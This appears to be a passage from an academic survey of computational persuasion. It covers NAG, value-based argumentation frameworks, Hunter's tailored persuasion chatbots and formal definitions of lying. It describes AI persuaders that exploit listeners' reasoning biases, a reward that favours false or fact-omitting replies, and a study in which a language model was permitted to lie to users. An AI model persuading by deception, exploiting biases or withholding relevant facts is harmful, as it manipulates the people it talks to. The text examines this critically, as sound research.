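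Kock replies that the critics define rhetoric by the wrong feature. Most leading rhetoricians since Aristotle have defined it by its subject, which is what people can decide to do, especially as citizens. A government, for example, can deliberate about whether to build an atomic bomb. Scientists once argued about whether atoms exist, but they could not deliberate about it, because no decision of theirs would make atoms exist.

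Only truth is at stake in a question of fact, whereas an action can be good in some respects and bad in others. Kock mentions a law that invades people's privacy to protect them from terrorism. Citizens who care about both privacy and security can still weigh them differently, so the strength of an argument for the law varies with the audience. This is a reason to include the audience's values in a model of argument, even if every speaker is honest. It does not answer the charge that rhetoric is cheating, since a speaker can still lie about how much security the law would bring.

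Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, make a similar distinction using the philosopher John Searle's notion of *direction of fit*. Beliefs about the present and past have to fit the world, and since there is only one world, a question of fact has a right answer. When we decide what to do, we try to make the world fit our desires, which can reasonably differ from person to person. In an example from Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), two travellers both choose rationally when one takes the train because she prefers comfort to speed and the other takes a plane because he has the opposite preference.

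### Grasso's model: passing value from one thing to another

Floriana Grasso tried to make these ideas precise enough for a program that writes persuasive text. In *Towards Computational Rhetoric*, she calls an argument rhetorical if it relies heavily on how the audience sees the world and deals more with value judgements than with establishing what is true.

Her model begins with an ontology O, a map of the subject under discussion. It contains a set of concepts, C_O, and a set of relationships between them, R_O. The expression

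r_k(c_i, c_j), with r_k ∈ R_O and c_i, c_j ∈ C_O,

means that the concepts c_i and c_j stand in the relationship r_k. One might be a more general form of the other, for example, or both might help to define a third. A concept can have good or bad value, and a rhetorical argument passes value from one concept to another. Suppose a council wants residents to support a new tram line. If the residents already value clean air, the council can point out that trams pollute less than cars, and some of the good value of clean air passes to the tram line. An opponent could pass on bad value by linking the tram line to years of roadworks.

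Grasso also wanted to model how a speaker puts the argument into words, so she combines the definition with rhetorical schemas based on the New Rhetoric and on theories of what makes a text coherent.

Few earlier systems met her standard. A 1996 system by Reed, Long, Fox and Garagnani distinguished facts from personal opinions and cultural maxims, which she considered a rhetorical idea. But it built its arguments from rules of logical inference and focused on how claims support each other, so she classed it as dialectical, meaning that it took too little account of the audience.

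Grasso found different gaps in other systems. Maybury's 1993 text generator treated arguments as acts that change a hearer's beliefs or goals, but it had no measure of how well they did so. Carenini and Moore's advice system fitted its recommendations to the user's values but did not use rhetorical devices. Sycara's PERSUADER, which modelled labour negotiations, came closer to what she wanted because it chose arguments to change how much the other party cared about an issue. But it ranked threats and promises as the strongest arguments and appeals to universal principles as the weakest. That ranking may be realistic for wage disputes, which are negotiations, but it would not suit a persuasion dialogue.

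### A machine with a setting for scruples

In the 1990s Ingrid Zukerman, Kevin Korb and Richard McConachy built a program called NAG, short for Nice Argument Generator. *A Cognitive Model of Argumentation*, by Korb, McConachy and Zukerman, defines a "nice" argument as one that persuades its audience while staying as close to correct as possible. NAG's *normative model* estimates how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, and its *user model* estimates how strongly a particular listener will believe the conclusion after hearing the argument. The program keeps adding evidence until the conclusion reaches a target level of belief in both models or the program runs out of time or material.

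An "attitude" setting determined how far NAG could exploit the listener's errors. According to Grasso, it ran from "orthodox", which allowed only correct inferences, to "licentious", which allowed anything that made the argument more effective.

The user model included three errors that psychologists had found in human reasoning. *Belief bias* is giving too much weight to evidence for what one already believes and too little to evidence against it. *Overconfidence* is exaggerating how likely common events are and how unlikely rare ones are. The *base rate fallacy* is ignoring how common something is in general. In a well-known experiment on the third error, 85% of the cabs in a city are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was Blue. The probability that it was Blue is

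(0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85) ≈ 0.41,

but most people answer 0.8, as if the two companies had equally many cabs. A program arguing that the cab was Blue could simply cite the witness and leave the listener to make the mistake.

McConachy, Korb and Zukerman, in *A Bayesian Approach to Automating Argumentation*, give the formula by which the user model revises a belief. For a conclusion N and pieces of evidence N₁ to Nₙ,

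O(N | N₁, …, Nₙ) = O(N) × ∏ᵢ (λᵢ × belbiasᵢ × overconfᵢ × baserateᵢ).

O stands for the odds, and λᵢ is how many times more probable the i-th piece of evidence is if N is true than if N is false. Without the last three factors, this is the standard rule for combining independent pieces of evidence. Each of those factors represents one of the errors and equals 1 if the listener is not prone to that error.

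An example about hiring shows the effect. Professor H knows and likes a job applicant, Dr A, and already puts the probability that she will publish often at 0.8. She has good qualifications and earlier publications but interviewed badly. In the normative model, the two points in her favour have weights of 0.4 and 0.5 and the interview has a weight of −0.1, which gives a probability of 0.7. In the model of Professor H, belief bias changes the favourable weights to 0.5 and 0.65 and the interview's weight to −0.02, which gives a probability of 0.9. If the aim is to make him very confident, a permissive setting lets NAG present these few facts and rely on his bias. A stricter setting requires it to find more evidence.

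Modelling a listener's faults can also lead to a fuller argument, with more of the relevant evidence. Professor J has rejected Dr C after reading only that he trained and worked at weak universities. NAG needs to mention only Dr C's publications and references to persuade a listener who isn't overconfident, but because Professor J is, it also mentions Dr C's ability and his book contract.

Grasso did not count NAG as rhetorical, even though it was built to persuade. She thought that it adapted its arguments for persuasion only by leaving out steps in the reasoning, and that it ignored values. Her first point, which rests on a 1996 description, does not fit the Professor H example, where a permissive setting lets NAG exploit his bias. Her second point holds, because NAG is designed to change how probable a listener thinks a claim is, such as the claim that Dr A will publish often. It does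 not address whether the department should care more about publications than about teaching.

This work does not show how well NAG would have persuaded real people. By 1998, McConachy and colleagues had run it on five scenarios with a "normal" attitude that allowed small departures from correctness, but they were still planning to test its effect on users' beliefs.

### Attacks that fail

Bench-Capon added values to Dung's argumentation frameworks. In Dung's original version, an accepted argument defeats everything it attacks, which suits questions of fact better than choices. Atkinson and Bench-Capon imagine that Sarah cannot both buy a new car and go on holiday. The argument for buying the car attacks her holiday plans, but if she prefers the holiday, she can acknowledge the objection and go anyway. The same argument would lead Jeremy, who loves cars, to cancel his holiday.

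Bench-Capon defines a *value-based argumentation framework* as

VAF = ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩.

AR and attacks are the arguments and attacks of Dung's framework. V is a set of values, the function val assigns to each argument the value that it promotes, and P is the set of possible audiences. An audience here is simply a ranking of the values, so two people with the same ranking count as the same audience. An argument A *defeats* an argument B for an audience a if

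- A attacks B, and
- a does not rank val(B) above val(A).

An attack succeeds if both arguments promote the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values. To find which arguments an audience should accept, one deletes the failed attacks and applies Dung's method to the arguments and the remaining attacks.

In the tax debate, the argument for equality and the argument for enterprise attack each other. Dung's grounded labelling leaves both undecided, as it did with the two arguments about Nixon's pacifism. If an audience ranks equality above enterprise, the attack on the argument for equality fails, so the audience accepts that argument and rejects the other. An audience with the opposite ranking accepts the argument for enterprise and rejects the argument for equality.

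Bench-Capon proved that an audience has exactly one set of arguments to accept if it ranks all the values and no circle of attacks consists entirely of arguments for one value. Any circle then contains arguments for at least two values, so somewhere in it an argument for a lower value attacks an argument for a higher one. This attack fails, which breaks the circle. With no circles left, every argument is either accepted or rejected.

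### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal theorists Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he runs to the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether he was justified and whether he owes her compensation.

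There are four arguments to begin with:

- A: Hal was justified, because a person may use someone else's property to save their own life. (Value: life)
- B: It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. (Value: property)
- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. (Value: property)
- D: Hal should be allowed the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, since nobody should die of poverty, and so he need not pay even if he can. (Value: life)

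The attacks form a chain, D → C → B → A. Coleman's version stops at C and implies that Hal may take the insulin but must pay. Christie added D to show that he need not pay.

| Argument | Value | Dung's framework, without values | Life ranked above property | Property ranked above life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: he need not pay | life | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| C: compensation protects her rights | property | rejected | rejected | accepted |
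| B: he infringed her rights | property | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| A: he was justified | life | rejected | accepted | accepted |

Suppose the audience ranks life above property. D defeats C, which leaves no effective objection to B, so the audience accepts B. But B's attack on A fails, because A promotes the higher value. This audience thinks Hal infringed Carla's rights and was justified in doing so.

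If the audience ranks property above life, D's attack on C fails, and C defeats B because both promote property. A's only attacker is then defeated, so A is accepted again. This audience also thinks that Hal was justified, but only because compensation would remove the wrong. Without values, A would be rejected, because D would defeat C and B would then defeat A.

### Some audiences and every audience

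Bench-Capon calls an argument *subjectively acceptable* if at least one audience should accept it, and *objectively acceptable* if every audience should, however it ranks the values. An argument that no audience should accept is *indefensible*. In the insulin case, A and D are objectively acceptable, while B and C are acceptable only to some audiences. "Objectively" here means that differences in values give nobody a reason to reject the argument, not that the argument is true. A speaker can therefore hope to persuade people of it without first changing what they care about.

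A new argument can remove that status. Suppose a critic adds F, which attacks A on the grounds that Hal put Carla's life in danger. A defender can use C to reply that Carla's life is not in danger if Hal compensates her properly. Because F promotes life and C promotes property, this reply works only for an audience that ranks property above life. An audience that ranks life first must now accept F and reject A, even though A is itself an argument for saving a life.

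The usual version of the story avoids this result by adding a fact, G: Hal checked that Carla had plenty of insulin. Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank above all others. He argues that people may choose between life and property, but that ignoring a fact because they care about something else is wishful thinking. G therefore defeats F for every audience, and A is objectively acceptable again.

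If the fact is in dispute, the listener can resist more easily. Let H be the claim that Carla did not have plenty of insulin. G and H attack each other and have equal rank, so believing either is defensible. A listener who ranks life first and wants to condemn Hal can choose H. Bench-Capon allows the listener this choice but not the speaker, whose case must succeed whichever claim the listener chooses. A persuader should therefore settle the facts before arguing about values.

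Working out what one audience should accept is quick, but checking every audience can be slow because the number of possible rankings grows from two with two values to 120 with five. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that deciding whether some audience should accept an argument is NP-complete, and that deciding whether every audience should is coNP-complete, so no fast general method is known for either problem. Bench-Capon expects this to matter little in practice, because many disputes involve only two or three values.

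### Does the audience's prejudice decide?

A critic could object that the framework makes an argument's success depend on prejudice. Suppose Hal is a foreigner, and an audience cares more about keeping foreigners out of local homes than about saving lives. For this audience, an argument that Hal should never have entered the house defeats A. The framework calculates this defeat the same way it does for an audience that ranks property above life.

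Atkinson and Bench-Capon reply by appealing to direction of fit. Arguments from fact always rank highest, so an audience's preferences can decide only what to do, not what the facts are. Searle argued that even perfectly rational people with perfect information may disagree about what to do because their values differ. Judges disagree in the same way. The US Supreme Court decided almost a fifth of its cases by five votes to four between 2000 and 2018, and nobody concludes that the four dissenting judges were irrational.

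This answers the charge that anything goes, but it does not separate a reasonable ranking from a bigoted one. Bench-Capon excludes the worst cases by assuming that everyone involved accepts the values in the framework as good. A modeller can also restrict P to certain rankings, but the framework does not specify which to leave out. The special rank of fact does not help with prejudices that take the form of false beliefs, such as the belief that most foreigners are thieves. If the modeller includes that belief as a factual argument and nobody attacks it, it will outrank every value.

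The objection is most damaging if one treats acceptability to an audience as the standard for what is right. The framework is more plausible as an account of what a speaker needs to know, because someone who wants to change a prejudiced audience's mind has to know which of its preferences keeps it from accepting the argument.

### Premises the speaker does not share

A speaker who argues from the audience's values may have to use arguments that the speaker rejects. Suppose a speaker ranks life above property and thinks that Hal was justified and owes Carla nothing. If her listener ranks property first, she will do best to argue that compensation would protect Carla's rights, since that is why such a listener should accept A. But by her own ranking, D defeats this argument.

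In *Agreeing to Differ*, Bench-Capon recognises that persuasion can require a line of reasoning that the speaker does not find persuasive. He thinks the speaker can still be sincere, because she believes the conclusion for other reasons. This is a fair defence of what she says about Hal's justification, but a weaker one of what she says about compensation, because the listener may come to believe that Hal has to pay, which she denies. She has misled the listener about compensation, as Parsons and colleagues use the word, since she would not accept the claim herself, but she has not misled the listener about whether Hal was justified.

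Bench-Capon's defence also depends on what the speaker believes, which his framework does not represent. A VAF includes arguments, values and audiences, but no speaker, so a lawyer who privately considers Hal a thief could use the same arguments with the same success. McConachy and colleagues partly guard against this in NAG by requiring its premises to be acceptable in the normative model as well as to the listener. This rules out premises that the program's own information contradicts, but the program can still exploit errors in the listener's reasoning.

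The framework also treats each audience's ranking as fixed when assessing arguments, but speakers often try to change it. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca treated *presence*, the prominence a speaker gives to part of a subject, as central. *Linguistically Sound Arguments* (2002) recounts that they thought a speaker could make something seem more valuable "through verbal magic alone". A vivid description of Hal collapsing on the doorstep might move a listener to put life above property without adding an argument to the graph. A speaker may also not know the ranking in advance. Bench-Capon lets it emerge during the dialogue, while other models estimate the listener's views with probabilities.

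Finally, Bench-Capon assumes that the parties agree on which arguments are relevant and which ones attack each other. This keeps the example manageable, but it excludes speakers who hide information. Suppose Hal's lawyer knows that Hal took Carla's last dose and does not mention it. If nobody else thinks of the danger to her, F never enters the framework, and every audience should accept that Hal was justified.

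## Persuasion as choosing what will move the listener: computational persuasion

A value-based framework determines which arguments an audience should accept, given how the audience ranks its values. A doctor with five minutes to persuade a patient to stop smoking has to decide what to say, given what the patient already believes. Since the mid-2010s, Anthony Hunter of University College London and his colleagues have built programs that make this kind of decision.

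In *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change*, Hunter (2016) uses the term *computational persuasion* for the study of the dialogues, listener models and strategies of *automated persuasion systems*. These are programs that argue with a user to get the user to believe or do something. Hunter wants to build systems that persuade a reasonable proportion of their users, not to explain how people persuade each other, and he denies that persuasion has rules that a persuader must follow. For example, a teenager may ignore a government safety expert's advice to wear a cycle helmet but take the same advice from a celebrity who knows less about helmets.

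The systems still use Dung's graphs of arguments and attacks, but only as a map of what each side could say.

### Degrees of belief in arguments

Work on a system starts with the graph. The designers choose a *persuasion goal*, which is the argument they want the user to accept, and then collect the objections that users might have and the possible replies. Hunter and Potyka (2017), in *Updating Probabilistic Epistemic States in Persuasion Dialogues*, give a small example about smoking:

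- Goal: giving up smoking will be good for your health.
- Appetite: I would eat more and gain too much weight.
- Anxiety: I would become anxious and lose too much weight.
- Eating course: a healthy eating course would help you manage your weight.
- Yoga: a yoga class would help you relax.

The appetite and anxiety arguments attack the goal, the eating course attacks the appetite argument, and yoga attacks the anxiety argument. Dung's method accepts the goal because both objections have an answer. The result is the same for every smoker, so it doesn't help decide which answer a particular smoker needs to hear.

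To represent individual listeners, Hunter and others use the *epistemic approach* to probabilistic argumentation. It describes a listener's state of mind as a probability distribution P over all the sets of arguments in the graph, where each set is one combination of arguments that the listener might believe. The listener's degree of belief in an argument A is the total probability of the sets that contain it:

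P(A) = Σ P(X), summed over all sets X with A ∈ X.

Suppose a graph has only two arguments, A and B. If the probability is 0.6 for believing both, 0.2 for only A, 0.1 for only B and 0.1 for neither, then P(A) = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and P(B) = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. A listener believes an argument if its probability is above 0.5 and disbelieves it if its probability is below 0.5.

If B attacks A, this listener believes both an argument and an objection to it. Hunter and Potyka call a distribution *rational* if that never happens, meaning that P(A) ≤ 0.5 whenever B attacks A and P(B) > 0.5. A designer can require rationality to model careful reasoners or leave it out to model ordinary users.

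The epistemic approach allows verdicts that Dung's does not. In the bank example, Charles had heard that the state would save Hortis and knew of no reply, so under the labelling he had to reject the claim that Hortis would fail. In the epistemic approach, he can distrust the minister without having a counterargument. If he believes the minister's promise only to degree 0.1, he can believe the claim to degree 0.9.

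### Estimating beliefs and concerns

The fullest test of these ideas concerned university tuition fees in the United Kingdom, which were then £9,000 a year at most universities. For *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) wrote 146 arguments based on newspapers and online forums and arranged them into two overlapping graphs, one with the goal of keeping the fee and one with the goal of abolishing it. An argument that defended the goal in one graph typically attacked it in the other.

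The system needed to estimate how strongly each new user believed each argument, but users would lose patience if it asked about them all. Hadoux and colleagues therefore divided the arguments into 13 groups and had 80 other people rate the arguments in each group on a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Opinions often fell into clusters. For the argument that everyone should contribute to universities because the whole economy benefits, ratings were concentrated at both extremes and in the middle. An average would have hidden this pattern, so the researchers fitted a weighted mixture of beta distributions to the ratings. To model a new user, the system draws a starting belief at random from the mixture.

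The model also includes the user's *concerns*, which are things that matter to them, such as student debt or the quality of teaching. Hadoux and colleagues illustrate the difference between beliefs and concerns with a fundraiser who stops a professor outside a university. The professor may fully believe that a hospital pays for both cancer research and hearing equipment, but mentioning the research is more likely to win a donation from someone who cares about research. Concerns resemble Bench-Capon's values, except that they make a reply more or less appealing and never cancel an attack.

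At least 40 people labelled each group of arguments with the concerns it touched on, and another 110 ranked the concerns. On average they put education first, student well-being second and government finances last. They also took a ten-item personality test and answered questions about their age, sex, studies and children. A program learned from their answers to predict how a new user would rank the concerns.

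### Changing the model as the dialogue goes on

A persuader has to predict how each argument will change what the listener believes. Hunter and Potyka define several update rules for different kinds of listener. A *trusting* listener fully believes whatever argument the persuader presents and stops believing every argument that conflicts with it. A *strict* listener does this only if they do not already believe an objection to the new argument.

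The tuition fee system used a more gradual rule, which gave each argument three values: an initial belief (init), a belief after the attacks on it (att), and a final belief that also accounted for the replies to those attacks (reinst). Only arguments raised in the dialogue counted.

1. Multiply together (1 − init(B)) for every attacker B of A. If the listener believes at least one of the attackers, att(A) is init(A) times this product. Otherwise att(A) = init(A).
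2. Multiply together (1 − reinst(B)) for every attacker B of A, and call the result k. If the listener ends up believing none of the attackers, reinst(A) = att(A) + k × (1 − att(A)). Otherwise reinst(A) = att(A).

An argument with no attackers keeps its initial value. A believed objection lowers belief in an argument, and a good reply to the objection restores some or all of that belief.

Suppose two smokers, Ruth and Ian, are unsure about quitting and will not say why. The system therefore treats both worries as raised, and it has time for only one reply. The numbers here are invented.

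| | Ruth | Ian |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief in the goal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Initial belief in the appetite argument | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Initial belief in the anxiety argument | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Initial belief in either reply | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Predicted belief in the goal after the eating course reply | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Predicted belief in the goal after the yoga reply | 0.08 | 0.67 |

The two worries reduce Ruth's belief in the goal to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08. If the system mentions the eating course, her belief in the appetite argument falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2. She now believes neither worry, so her belief in the goal rises to 0.08 + (0.8 × 0.8) × 0.92 ≈ 0.67. If the system mentions yoga instead, she still believes the appetite argument, so her belief in the goal stays at 0.08. For Ian the results are reversed, so the better reply depends on the listener model even when the graph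 and goal are the same.

Ruth's final belief is higher than her initial one. Persuasion requires this increase, but it fits poorly with the reasons given for the rule. Hadoux and colleagues say they assume that a defended argument does not fully regain its original standing, as an earlier study of human reasoning found, but their formula does not guarantee this. They also acknowledge that nobody has checked the way such rules weaken the effect of more distant arguments against data.

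Concerns can change the choice again. Suppose the system has a second answer to Ruth's worry about her weight, that the money she saves on cigarettes will pay for a gym. She would believe this to degree 0.9, so the rule predicts a final belief in the goal of 0.76, better than the 0.67 for the eating course. But the eating course appeals to a concern for health and the gym argument to a concern for money, and 80% of people like Ruth put health first. For a single reply with one concern and one alternative, the *concern score* is 1 minus the share of people who would have preferred the alternative's concern. That gives 0.8 for the eating course and 0.2 for the gym. The system multiplies this score by the final belief:

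- eating course: 0.8 × 0.67 ≈ 0.54;
- gym: 0.2 × 0.76 ≈ 0.15.

It therefore recommends the eating course, although Ruth would find the gym argument more believable. Hadoux and colleagues chose multiplication so that an argument weak on either count would score low, and they say other combinations would also fit their framework.

### Searching the possible dialogues

Real dialogues last longer than one reply, and a good opening can still lead to failure. To compare whole dialogues, the designers use a *decision tree*, which branches wherever the system or the user has a choice. Each path from the root to an endpoint is one possible dialogue.

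The best move depends partly on how likely the user is to stay in the dialogue. Hunter describes a choice between a strong argument that needs several further moves to support it and a weaker one that needs none. As an invented example, suppose the strong argument persuades 80% of those who hear it out, but 40% of users leave before the end, while the weaker one persuades 60% of those who hear it out and only 10% leave. If those who leave remain unpersuaded, the strong argument persuades 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of all users and the weaker one 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%.

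A dialogue tree with over a hundred arguments is far too large to search completely, so the tuition fee system used *Monte Carlo tree search*, a sampling method also used by the Go program AlphaGo. The method follows the most promising line found so far, adds the possible next moves, simulates the rest of the dialogue, and credits the resulting score to the moves that led there. The system repeated this 1,000 times before each turn and made the move with the best score. Users waited between half a second and five seconds.

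To simulate a user's reply, the program draws the user's belief in each available objection from the survey data and discards the objections the user would not believe. It ranks the rest by belief and concern and keeps a random number of objections from the top of the list, since people do not always voice every objection.

### The tuition fee experiment

Hadoux and colleagues recruited 261 British adults online and could use the results of 245. Each participant used a slider from −3 to 3 to show how strongly they were against or for abolishing the fee, and could not choose 0. A chatbot then argued for the opposite side. For 126 people, it chose its arguments with the listener model and the tree search. For the other 119, it picked at random from the counterarguments available in the same graphs. Afterwards, everyone used the slider again.

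| | Tailored arguments | Random arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 126 | 119 |
| Average change in belief | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Average size of change, ignoring direction | 0.308 | 0.321 |
| Moved towards the chatbot's goal | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Before-and-after test (Wilcoxon signed-rank) | p = 0.018 | p = 0.836 |

Hadoux and colleagues concluded that the tailored system was better because the before-and-after change was statistically significant with tailored arguments and not with random ones. That does not follow, because one result can be significant and another not without any reliable difference between them. Here the averages differ by 0.023 points on a scale that spans six points. In dialogues where the chatbot had answered every objection, the random system had the larger average change, 0.203 against 0.165.

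The original abstract called the tailored system "superior" to the random one, but in the journal version, *Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion*, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2023) say only that they compared the two. They also report that participants' opinions after the dialogue did not differ significantly between the groups. Tailoring may still have helped a little, because opinions about fees vary so widely that this test could easily miss a small benefit, but the experiment did not establish that it did. The experiment also did not include a system that used only beliefs or only concerns, which would have shown whether either part of the model was useful.

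*Computational Persuasion and Explainable AI* (Hunter, 2021) summarises an earlier study of commuting by bicycle, in which tailoring to concerns alone did somewhat better. The chatbot had 51 arguments and eight concerns, such as comfort, safety and personal finances. If a user objected that cycle lanes cost the city too much, it could reply that cycling brings in tax revenue or that it is cheaper than driving, and it chose the second reply for someone who cared most about their own money. Among 100 participants, the tailored and random systems each moved 6% of their users from a negative to a positive view. The random system also moved 4% the other way, while the tailored system moved nobody that way. The tailored system did better only because it put fewer people off, but the overall difference was statistically significant.

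Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) likewise found that a chatbot could become more persuasive by using arguments and concerns collected from people (*Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*).

These experiments are now dated. In their 2024 survey, *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots*, Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT outperformed those built on argument graphs, though their replies were harder to explain. Newer work applies the idea of a listener model to language models. *ToMAP* (2025) describes how to train a language model to persuade with the help of a model of its opponent, and in *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) a language model writes a one-line description of what the other person believes.

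### Menus, sliders and the persuader's goal

Users of the tuition fee system ticked their objections on a menu instead of typing them. If none applied, they could tick that they still agreed or disagreed. Hunter had proposed menus in 2016 because he thought it unrealistic at the time to expect a program to understand free text well enough. With a menu, however, the system could deal only with objections its designers had foreseen. In 15% of the tailored dialogues and 18% of the random ones, the user at some point disagreed for a reason that was not on the menu.

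A menu can also give people objections they had not thought of. This might be why some participants moved away from the chatbot's goal, though the experiment did not test it. A later chatbot by Chalaguine and Hunter let users type their own arguments and looked for the closest match among more than 1,000 that the researchers had collected from the public. A designer who uses a language model no longer needs a fixed list.

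The studies also rely on people's own reports of what they believe. They count persuasion as successful when the listener moves a slider. This is closer to a change of mind than the concession that counts as success in the formal dialogues of the dialectical view, but it is still a public report. Hadoux and colleagues recognise that participants may misunderstand the question, answer carelessly or lie, and they suggest inferring belief from several simpler questions. They measured belief just after the conversation, so their results do not show whether it lasted or led people to act, which is the aim when a health service encourages exercise.

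The system asked users directly about the fee but estimated their beliefs about all the other arguments from other people's ratings. It also predicted their concerns and assumed these stayed the same throughout the dialogue. Hadoux and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that the dialogues were short and contained no arguments meant to change what people cared about. The assumption is reasonable for their experiment, but it leaves out much of what Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca thought speakers do.

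The persuader sets the goal. Chalaguine, Hadoux and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare* that the user may want something different. For example, the persuader may want the user to eat more fruit and less chocolate, while the user wants comfort food.

One response is to include the user's wishes in the calculation. *Machine Learning for Utility Prediction in Argument-Based Computational Persuasion* (Donadello, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) gives each possible ending of a dialogue two values, one for the system and one for the user. In its example, about eating less red meat, the user's reply leads to one of two branches, and the system then chooses the ending.

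| Branch | Ending | Value to the system | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | 2 | 2 |
| First | b | 3 | 6 |
| Second | c (white meat) | 4 | 7 |
| Second | d (fish) | 6 | 4 |

The system would choose b in the first branch and d in the second, because those endings are better for it. A user who foresees this takes the first branch, because b is worth 6 to them and d only 4. The dialogue ends at b, although the system would have preferred d and the user c. The user's wishes therefore limit what the system can achieve but do not determine the goal.

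*Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024) points out that experts usually set the numerical values by hand. Donadello and colleagues suggest that experts could base the system's values on medical evidence, and they train a program to predict the user's values from a few questions. Their tests in simulations and a case study on healthy eating gave promising results.

Designers can also choose a different kind of goal. *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) evaluates a chatbot by whether people come to see good reasons for the view they oppose, so the chatbot can succeed even if they keep their opinion.

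### An objective without truth

The tuition fee system chose its moves to maximise the quantity

Reward(D) = ConcernScore(D) × reinst(goal)

for a dialogue D. Neither factor depends on whether the arguments in D are true. The same holds for the simpler objective in Hunter and Potyka, which is the listener's estimated belief in the goal at the end of the dialogue. They describe their graph as containing arguments that the system knows but does not necessarily believe.

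The experiment illustrates the gap. The chatbot argued for keeping the fee with people who wanted to abolish it, and for abolishing it with people who wanted to keep it. It used the same formula in both cases, although at most one of these goals can be right.

The formula can give a false reply a higher reward than an honest one, as Ruth's case shows. Suppose someone adds a third reply to her worry about weight, that nobody gains weight after giving up smoking. This is false, but Ruth would believe it to degree 0.95. The update rule predicts that her belief in the goal would rise to 0.79. Like the eating course, the reply appeals to health, so its reward is 0.8 × 0.79 ≈ 0.63, compared with 0.54 for the honest reply.

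The simplest way for a designer to prevent this is to keep false arguments out of the graph. Another is to multiply each reply's reward by the probability that the reply is true, based on the best evidence the designer has. If that probability is 0.95 for the eating course and 0.01 for the false claim, the rewards become about 0.51 and 0.006. The older program NAG had a safeguard of this kind in its normative model.

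Hunter acknowledges that persuasion in general has no such requirement, writing that arguments "can be inconsistent, irrational, untrue, etc. if they persuade". He adds that such arguments may backfire with some audiences and may be objectionable on moral, ethical or regulatory grounds. His example is the argument that homeopathy works because it has survived for so long, which some people find convincing.

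The programme's main defence is that its uses are benign. Hunter lists people who could benefit from changing their behaviour, including diabetics who need to manage their condition, drivers who text at the wheel and households that could save energy. Chalaguine, Hadoux and colleagues add cancer screening. They argue that existing health apps, which rely on diaries, reminders and games, do little for people who lack information or hold mistaken beliefs, and that arguments could help these people.

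In 2021 Hunter described the primary aim of computational persuasion as providing useful information and overturning misconceptions, neither of which he considered manipulative. He classed emotional arguments, framing and appeals to authority as mildly manipulative. He considered it substantially manipulative to be dishonest or to exploit a listener's biases, ignorance or errors.

This defence works well for a health service that checks every argument before it enters the graph, because medical evidence then supports the goal and the designers' honesty makes up for what the formula leaves out. It works less well for the method itself, which is not tied to health. Hunter observes that sales and marketing depend heavily on persuasion, and a company could use the same search to sell cigarettes. It could also use the listener model, since an estimate of a person's mistaken beliefs is as useful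 for exploiting them as for correcting them.

The defence weakens further when a language model writes the arguments during the conversation, because the designers can no longer check them all in advance. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers deliberately removed the restriction. They told the language model that the user had signed a waiver about possible deception, and that it could lie if this made its side more persuasive.

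A term for truth would rule out the false claim about weight, but the system could still omit relevant facts. Suppose the eating course has a six-month waiting list. The system could tell Ruth, truthfully, that the course would help her manage her weight, but leave out the wait because mentioning it would lower the predicted belief in the goal.

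## What counts as deceiving: lies, bullshit and half-truths

If the system tells Ruth about the healthy eating course but doesn't mention the waiting list, everything it says is true. She may still think she can start next week. Whether the system has deceived her depends on the definition. Some formal definitions are based on the speaker's mind, in this case whether the system knew its answer would mislead her and whether it intended that. Others are based only on the move itself, which here gave Ruth part of the information the system had on the subject. Still others are based on what Ruth ended up believing. These definitions disagree about quite ordinary cases.

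### Lies and bullshit

Caminada begins with the speaker. He writes utters_A(p) for "A says that p" and K_A(p) for "A knows that p", and gives two formulas:

- lie: utters_A(p) ∧ K_A(¬p)
- bullshit: utters_A(p) ∧ ¬K_A(p) ∧ ¬K_A(¬p)

A liar says something they know is false, while a bullshitter, in the sense Caminada takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, says something without knowing whether it is true.

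Liars and bullshitters also tend to want different things. Caminada imagines a financial adviser who earns a commission on certain products. This adviser gains only if clients believe particular things about those products, and so has a reason to lie to them or mislead them. An adviser who charges by the hour earns the same whatever the client buys, but needs to seem knowledgeable. The easiest way to do that is to give confident advice without doing the research, and the opposite advice would have worked just as well.

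The formulas use the standard logic of knowledge, in which nobody can know something false. This has an odd result in a case that *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) adapts from Sartre's story *The Wall*. Soldiers demand that their prisoner Pablo tell them where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo thinks Ramon is at his family's house, so he says "the cemetery". But Ramon happens to be at the cemetery, and the soldiers kill him. Because Ramon was there, Pablo could not have known that he was elsewhere, so by Caminada's formula Pablo did not lie. Pablo also did not know that Ramon was at the cemetery, so the formula for bullshit fits him, even though he believed Ramon was elsewhere and meant to mislead the soldiers.

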